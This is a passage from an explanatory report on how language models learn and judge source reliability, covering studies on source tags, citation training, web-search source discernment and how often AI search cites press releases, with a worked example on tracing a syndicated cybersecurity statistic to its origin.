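| No junk | 100 | 100% |
| Seven eighths junk | 100 | as little as 5% |
| Seven eighths junk | 300 | 33% |
| Seven eighths junk | 1,000 | 77% |
| Seven eighths junk, with a tag on useful text | 100 | 50% |
| Seven eighths junk, with a tag on useful text | 300 | 100% |
| Seven eighths repetitive junk | 100 | 100% |

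Putting a single tag in front of the useful biographies recovered much of the loss. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that adding site names to web pages would let models learn, without being told, which sites are rich in knowledge.

But the junk biographies were as accurate as the useful ones and differed only in how rarely each person appeared. The tag therefore marked facts that would come up again, and the model learned which text was worth memorising. Syndicated statistics also come up repeatedly, so a model could learn to treat a newswire's address as a sign of text worth memorising, which is the opposite of what the dentist needs.

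The last row is more reassuring because the junk in that test, which described the same 1,000 people over and over, didn't stop the model from learning about anyone else. So forty reprints of Larkfield's press release probably wouldn't keep a model from learning other facts, but the danger is that it would learn the release itself.

### Learning which source is right

Two other experiments did use sources that were right or wrong. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on reports about 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained descriptions with no source, which matched one of the outlets and so showed which one was right. The researchers then asked about the other 20, for which the model had only the two conflicting reports:

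| How often TechNews was right | How often the model gave TechNews's description |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model had learned from the first 40 chatbots which outlet to follow on the rest. When TechNews was right 75% of the time, the model followed it nearly every time instead of matching that frequency. This was the better choice, because a model that always followed TechNews would be right in 75% of cases, while one that followed it 75% of the time would be right in only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%.

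A calibrated model would still be only 75% sure of those answers. Berglund and colleagues recorded which description the model gave but not how confident it was, so we can't tell from their results whether it treated TechNews as usually right or always right.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, went further and tested whether a source's record changes how much a model learns from it later. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. The experiment had two stages:

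1. The model received definitions of the aliases, along with questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two random tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers (xyz is Cleopatra, and xyz was a queen). Definitions with the unreliable tag never did.
2. The model received definitions of new aliases with both tags, this time without any questions or answers.

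The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. It answered better when the definition had come with the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage showed that the tag was reliable. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it was greater in larger models. It also depended on the format, and disappeared when the definition gave the famous name before the alias.

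When the researchers asked for the person's name directly, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. This result remains unexplained, but the model may have learned to distrust the bad source more than to trust the good one.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, whose model adopted the claims in planted documents almost regardless of how credible their sources seemed. This is probably because the planted documents all agreed. The model's training included no case in which a credible source was right and a doubtful one wrong, so it had nothing from which to learn which sources to trust. In both the tag and outlet experiments, by contrast, other training text showed which sources were right.

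For many security statistics, including the 60% claim, no such text exists. A model could still learn about a vendor's reliability from claims that other pages confirm or refute, such as which software flaw an attacker used. But a vendor that is right about software flaws can be wrong about how many businesses close.

### Mixed and borrowed addresses

Real sites also give much less consistent signals than the invented sources did. A vendor's site may hold careful incident research next to sales copy. A newspaper's site may carry press releases next to its own reporting, as the AAP site did with PR Newswire's release. The numbers in this example are invented:

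| Where the claim appears | Number of claims | Share that are right | Share right on the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's site, incident research | 40 | 90% | 54% |
| Vendor's site, sales copy | 60 | 30% | 54% |
| Newspaper's site, own reporting | 95 | 95% | 92% |
| Newspaper's site, press releases | 5 | 40% | 92% |

A model that based its confidence only on the site's name would be underconfident in the vendor's research and overconfident in its sales copy. Its worst error would be on the newspaper's site, where it would be 92% confident in press releases that are right 40% of the time. Yet its confidence would match its accuracy on each site as a whole, so its expected calibration error would be zero. Testers would have to score press releases separately to notice the problem.

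Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how reliable their tags were. When a tag was right half of the time, the model ignored it and relied on whether the definition fitted the answers. A model might treat the vendor's site the same way, which would be reasonable. When the tag was right 95% of the time, the model gave it more weight than the evidence. It absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than right definitions with the unreliable one, even though the answers in its training text contradicted the wrong definitions. A model could likewise give too much weight to a vendor's weak figure because it appeared on a good newspaper's site.

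Syndication makes this worse because every copy gets a different label. If forty newspapers post Larkfield's release, the model receives the 62% figure under forty respectable names, and none of the labels shows that the text came from one company. Deduplication could reduce the 41 copies (the newspapers' forty and the newswire's own) to one. But if it chose that copy at random, it would keep a newspaper's 40 times out of 41, and the label would not show where the text came from.

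Official sites have the same problem. Officials repeated the 60% claim too, so even a government address wouldn't protect a model from it.

Using the full address could separate a vendor's research pages from its blog, if the vendor keeps them in different sections of its site. Full addresses beat site names by half a point in *Beyond URLs*, but by only a tenth of a point in Gao and colleagues' tests. Neither comparison tested reliability.

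A better label would name the author or the kind of text, such as "press release from Larkfield", instead of the site that posted it. Developers could partly do this with existing tools, since the propella labels identify press releases and commercial bias. When several sites carry the same text, a developer could also give the copy that survives deduplication the earliest copy's label. This would work for reprints, but the trade journalist's article would still carry the magazine's name, because the journalist wrote a new text around Larkfield's figure.

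### Training a model to cite

A model could also learn to name the document behind an answer, so that the user can judge the source. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, using a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 100,000 documents about invented people, each with its own short identifying code. The model first learned the documents together with their codes. It then practised answering questions and citing the right document, using half of the documents, and the researchers tested it on the other half.

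The placement of the identifier made a large difference. With the identifier only at the beginning or end of each document, the model could rarely cite documents it hadn't practised on. With the identifier after every sentence, it answered 88.8% of questions correctly, and its first citation was right for 47.3% of those, so both answer and source were right for about 42% of all questions. Putting the identifier at the end also worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it.

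This improves on asking an ordinary model for its sources, which it may invent. Khalifa and colleagues restricted their model to existing identifiers, so it could cite the wrong document but not invent one.

Repeating the identifiers, however, made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The method also required several versions of each document, each with the sentences in a different order. The researchers suggest applying it only to sources known to be reliable, which would reduce the overhead but leave vendors' claims without citations.

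Each fact in the experiment also appeared in exactly one document. Larkfield's figure might appear in forty, and a model could cite any of them as a document that contains it. But the dentist needs to know who measured the figure, and a citation to the reseller's blog would not lead her to the survey. For a repeated claim, the training examples would have to reward citing the original study, and someone would first have to find that study.

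### Measuring the effect on confidence

One of these studies, by Higuchi and colleagues, measured calibration by comparing how confident the models were in each next symbol with how often they were right. The expected calibration error fell during training whether or not the training strings had labels, and it did not differ significantly between the models. This suggests that labels don't damage calibration in general. But the test covered symbols from artificial grammars, which contain no true or false claims and no unreliable sources.

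The effect on a finished chatbot is even less certain, because Gao and colleagues didn't study how metadata conditioning interacts with post-training. A model might learn in pretraining that a claim comes mainly from vendors, then learn in post-training to state it without mentioning them.

Berglund and colleagues' two outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, would be a good starting point for a direct test. Researchers could train a model on data in which TechNews is right 75% of the time and check whether the model reports about 75% confidence in each answer, as a calibrated model would. They could then republish BusinessNews's reports under the names of ten other outlets, some with good records on other subjects, and train a second model on the result. The copies add no evidence, so the second model should give the same answers with the same confidence. If it switched to BusinessNews's version,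 source labels alone would not protect a model against syndication.

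## Do models discount unreliable sources when they search the web?

A chatbot that searches the web gets each site's name along with the page, so it could give less weight to a site with a bad reputation. In the largest test of this, models changed their answers almost as much for unreliable news sites as for reliable ones.

### A test with 132 news sites

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models. Each trial worked as follows:

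1. A model answered a question whose numeric answer was known. The 4,248 questions came from trivia sets, real web searches, opinion surveys and World Bank data.
2. The researchers multiplied the true answer by a third, a half, one, two or three.
3. They told the model that a named news site had given the result as the answer, and asked what it thought now.

Half of the 132 sites were fairly reliable and half were not, according to a score that combines several existing ratings. Both halves had the same mix of popular and obscure sites. If *P*₁ is the model's first answer, *P*₂ its second and *R* the site's reliability, then

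$$\text{source discernment} = \rho\bigl(|P_1 - P_2|,\, R\bigr)$$

where *ρ* is a rank correlation. It is 1 if larger changes always go with more reliable sites, and 0 if there is no relation.

The researchers also measured truth discernment, which is whether a model changes its answer more when the claim is closer to the truth than its own answer. New York State, for example, has 62 counties. If a model first says 50, accepting a claim of 62 would reduce its error by 12, and accepting a claim of 124 would increase it by 50.

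| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

No model scored above 0.06 on source discernment. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising a claim that would improve its answer, but worse at using the source. Across all models, the size of the change correlated at 0.07 with a site's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability. Both correlations are tiny, but a preference for popular sites would favour syndicated marketing, because newswires advertise placement on well-known sites.

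These scores may understate how well models distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones. The formula compares changes across questions whose answers differ greatly in size, which would lower even a very discerning model's score. A second measure avoids this by comparing two sites on the same question with the same alteration. It gives the share of pairs in which the model changed its answer more for the more reliable site, counting each tie as half. Models scored 51–52%, but they kept their first answer in 48% of all trials, so many pairs may have been ties. Suppose 80% of pairs were ties, and the model changed its answer more for the more reliable site in 12% and for the less reliable one in 8%. The score would be 12% + 40% = 52%, although the model changed its answer more for the more reliable site in 60% of the pairs that weren't ties. Even then, the site's reputation would rarely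 have affected the answer.

The models could also have been sceptical because they had only a user's word that the site had made the claim. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore told two of the smaller models that the claim came from the models' own web search, but this didn't improve their source discernment.

When a model's first answers to a set of questions were less accurate, more of the changes it made after seeing search results went in the wrong direction. Models may therefore handle search results badly on subjects where their first answers are often wrong, which could include how many small businesses close after a cyberattack.

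GPT-5, the newest model in the study, is now more than a year old. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, tested newer but small models from OpenAI and Google. They asked the models to rank products from short descriptions and excerpts, and showed or hid the publishers' names. Showing the names changed the rankings only 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as repeating an identical prompt did. This suggests that publishers' names have little effect on newer models too, although the experiment didn't compare reliable publishers with unreliable ones.

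### Rating a source and using the rating

Ashkinaze and colleagues tried four prompts that might help:

| What the prompt told the model to do | Effect |
|---|---|
| Think step by step | Improved two measures related to truth |
| Treat the claim as evidence and weigh it by the source's reliability | Improved source discernment, but made the model change its answers too much and give up more right ones |
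| Rate the source from 0 to 1, then change the answer accordingly | Improved source discernment to 0.089 |
| Check first whether the original answer was right | Made the model keep more right answers |

With the third prompt, the models' reliability ratings correlated with the sites' actual scores at 0.41, so the models could partly tell which sites were reliable but misjudged some. The changes in their answers correlated with their own ratings at only 0.46, so they didn't fully apply the judgments they had made.

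Models do better when the prompt contains evidence about a source. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a log of two villagers' river forecasts. One villager had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. On new forecasts, the models put 15.5 to 41.1 points more credence in the better forecaster's word, on a 100-point scale. Taking the records at face value would justify a gap of 40 points, so at least one model used the log about as well as it could. A search engine could supply a similar record for each site, but no one has one for most security blogs.

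Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, tested whether models would ignore text that no careful reader would trust. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of various sources, from the Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy rants. Models then did three tasks, each time with an instruction to ignore untrustworthy documents. The table gives the error rates when the untrustworthy document was an anonymous rant:

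| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "I don't know" when only the rant has an answer | 99% | 47% | 100% |
| Choose between the rant and a New York Times article | 17% | 7% | 5% |
| Write a summary from both without using the rant | 33% | 7% | 42% |

Models were fairly good at choosing the better of two sources, especially the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. But when only the bad source had an answer, GPT-4o and o3 nearly always repeated it. The 60% claim about small businesses is such a case, because nobody knows the true share and only unreliable pages give a number.

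The first task is stricter than real life because a model would fail even if it gave the figure with a warning about its source. The documents were also artificial. Models did worse when Ahdritz and Kleiman used real news articles with one invented detail added. GPT-4o gave the Reuters version only 71% of the time when an article from an unreliable site contradicted it. Gemini sometimes explained that Reuters was more trustworthy but still answered "I don't know." A press release on a news site looks like news, so the results for real articles are probably the better guide to how models treat one.

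*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) found that a page's subject influenced models more than its quality. The study gave models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 pairs of conflicting passages from real web pages, without the pages' addresses. Adding a line that said a passage was about the question made it much more persuasive, while adding scientific references or a neutral tone didn't help and sometimes made it less persuasive. These models are long out of date, but vendors still write pages around customers' questions.

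### Who owns the pages that AI search cites?

A chatbot can only weigh the pages its search finds. Whether these come from independent media or from companies depends heavily on who is counting:

- Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, asked a search-enabled GPT model to rank consumer products. For software in the United States, 73% of its sources were independent media and 27% were companies' own sites. Google's results were 45% independent media and 44% companies' sites.
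- Chen and Koudas collected 396,188 citations in answers about American home internet. ChatGPT's model gave 64% of its citations to the providers' own sites, and Gemini's gave 17%.
- Kumar (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, counted about 78% of citations as going to corporate websites, mostly those of companies other than the one being tracked. Kumar works for Ranqo, which sells this kind of tracking.
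- *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports 12.9% for companies' official sites and 28.8% for news media.

This range is partly due to differences in the products and questions. Business software from small vendors is perhaps the closest of these markets to security products, and Chen and Koudas found that about half of every engine's citations in that market went to vendors' sites.

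Definitions explain much of the rest. Chen, Chen and colleagues had a model label each website as a whole, so everything on a news site counts as independent media, which would include the Australian news agency's copy of the PR Newswire release.

*What is AI Reading?* (2025), a study by Muck Rack, which sells software to publicists, reports that 82% of the links AI cites are "earned media", the industry's term for coverage a company didn't buy or publish itself. But the study also counts a company's own blog as earned media if the question wasn't about that company. Without these blogs, which made up 24% of all links, the share would be 58%.

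Suppose the dentist asks whether she needs an email filter, without naming Larkfield. The two methods would probably label the pages carrying Larkfield's figure like this:

| Page | Chen, Chen and colleagues | Muck Rack | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's blog | Brand | Third-party company (earned) | Larkfield |
| Reseller's blog | Brand | Third-party company (earned) | Larkfield |
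| News site's copy of the release | Independent media | Press release | Larkfield |
| Trade journalist's article | Independent media | Journalism | Larkfield |

Neither method records who supplied the figure, which the dentist would need to know. Even a site's owner can be hard to identify. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) points out that a site with a brand's name in its address may not belong to the brand.

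AI can also make copies look independent by rewording them. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four AI search tools 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection program classified about 16% of the sources the tools cited as AI-generated. Some of those pages may be accurate, but a reader can't easily tell whether they contain original research.

Citations also don't show everything that influenced an answer. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating them as a full list of the pages a system retrieved. In Chen and Koudas' tests, ChatGPT's model consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three.

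### How many citations are press releases?

Muck Rack's study found that press releases account for about 6% of AI citations. The study's summary puts the figure at 1%, five times as many as in July 2025. The summary's figure is too low because it counts only links to the three big newswires' own sites.

BuzzStream's *The Role of News Publications in AI Citations [New Data]* reports much lower figures from four million citations collected in early 2026:

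| What counts as a press release | Share of citations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A release that a news site such as Yahoo picked up | 0.04% | BuzzStream |
| Any page on a newswire's own site | 0.21% | BuzzStream |
| A page on one of three newswires' own sites | 1% | Muck Rack |
| A release or announcement in a company's own newsroom | 2.98% | BuzzStream |
| Press releases overall | about 6% | Muck Rack |

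The highest figure is 150 times the lowest. BuzzStream's three categories add up to 3.2%, about half of Muck Rack's total. The companies also used different questions and tools, which affects the results a lot. Newsroom pages made up 18% of the citations BuzzStream tracked in ChatGPT but about 3% across all the tools.

Both companies have an interest in the result. Muck Rack sells a tool for monitoring how brands appear in AI answers, and fast growth in press release citations makes such monitoring look urgent. BuzzStream's customers mostly work with news publications, and its article argues that newswire releases bring little exposure in AI. Either company could have reached its message by choosing a definition, without inventing anything.

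BuzzStream's 0.04% figure probably understates syndication. The article acknowledges that some sites repost releases without labelling them, and these copies could be counted as ordinary news. The figure is therefore only weak evidence that syndicated text rarely reaches chatbots.

### The disavowal or ten more copies

A web search could find the National Cybersecurity Alliance's disavowal of the 60% claim, or it could return ten more pages that repeat the claim. The result depends partly on how the question is worded.

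Chen and Koudas compared pages on the same website and found that those whose titles and paragraphs matched users' questions received more citations. A reseller's post called "60% of small businesses close after a cyberattack" closely matches a question about how many close. The Alliance's page is headed "Statement Regarding Incorrect Small Business Statistic", which better matches a question about whether the statistic is right, and the dentist would ask that only if they already doubted the claim.

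Chance also affects which pages a model cites. ChatGPT's model wrote new search queries every time, and only 15% of the pages cited across two same-day runs of a question appeared in both.

Suppose again that 285 pages repeat the claim and 15 correct it. If a search picked pages at random from these 300, at least one correction would appear 75% of the time in a set of 26 pages, but only 14% of the time in a set of three. So the chatbot would often read a correction, but the dentist would seldom see one among the three citations. Real searches aren't random, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

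The chatbot would then have to weigh one correction against 25 or so repetitions. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested a similar conflict on 13 open models in *Whose Facts Win?*. They showed each model two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, and measured how its answer shifted when they added sources. Most models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But simply repeating the less credible source's information could reverse the preference.

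This result is compatible with the near-zero source discernment in the news-site test. Schuster and colleagues compared kinds of source, such as a government agency and a social media user, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues compared news sites with one another. Their models also had no earlier answer to revise. So a model may treat a government agency as more credible than a social media user but barely distinguish careful news sites from careless ones.

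Preferring official sources wouldn't settle the 60% claim anyway, because officials have repeated it and the correction comes from a nonprofit.

Schuster and colleagues also developed a training method that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original source preferences. This is promising, but a model should still treat agreement between separate surveys as evidence.

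No known study tests this with security statistics. The commercial models that scored well on everyday security questions could search the web, but the graders didn't trace the figures in their answers. A direct test could give a chatbot the Alliance's statement along with one, three or ten pages repeating the 60% claim, then ask how likely a small business is to close after an attack. In a second version, each page would state that it took the figure from the same infographic. If adding more of these pages still made the chatbot more confident in the 60% figure, it would be treating repeats of one source as separate evidence.

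### Counting origins instead of pages

A prompt that asks a model to rate each website wouldn't catch a press release on a good newspaper's site. It would be better to ask who measured the figure. A person or a chatbot could find out like this:

1. **Write down the exact claim.** Include the number, the group, the event and the period, such as "60% of small businesses close within six months of a cyberattack".
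2. **Record the source that each page gives.** This may be a link, a name or nothing at all.
3. **Open that source and repeat.** Stop at a document that describes how someone measured the figure, or when there is nothing further to follow.
4. **Group the pages by where the trail ends.** Forty pages that lead to one survey count as one origin. Pages that lead nowhere count as none.
5. **Compare the measurement with the claim.** Check what the survey asked, whom it asked and when.
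6. **Search for corrections.** Look on the supposed source's own website, and add words such as "myth" or "withdrawn" to the search.

For three of the figures discussed earlier, this gives the following results. The page counts are invented:

| Claim | Pages | Origins | Does the origin support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of small businesses close within six months of a cyberattack | 285 | 0 | There isn't one |
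| 62% of small businesses suffer a phishing breach every year | 43 | 1 | No, Larkfield asked IT managers about incidents of any kind |
| 48% of breaches in Verizon's 2026 study involved a third party | 20 | 1 | Yes |

Ranking these claims by number of pages would put the worst one first. The number of origins doesn't measure quality either, since the second and third claims each have a single origin and only Step 5 separates them.

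Two reports that use the same data also count as one origin. Astra's list and IBM's own report both give IBM's figure for savings from AI tools, so together they are no stronger evidence than IBM's report alone. Two polls by different firms can still share a weakness, such as relying on managers' unverified answers.

Chatbots are well suited to this work because they can open dozens of pages quickly, but no known study measures how accurately they do it. They should have to quote the passage that describes the measurement, because models have invented sources when asked for them. If the search finds no such passage, the chatbot should tell the dentist that it found many pages with the figure but no study behind it. The study may be offline or behind a paywall, so the figure could still be true, but failing to find the study is a good reason not to base a $5,000 purchase on the figure.
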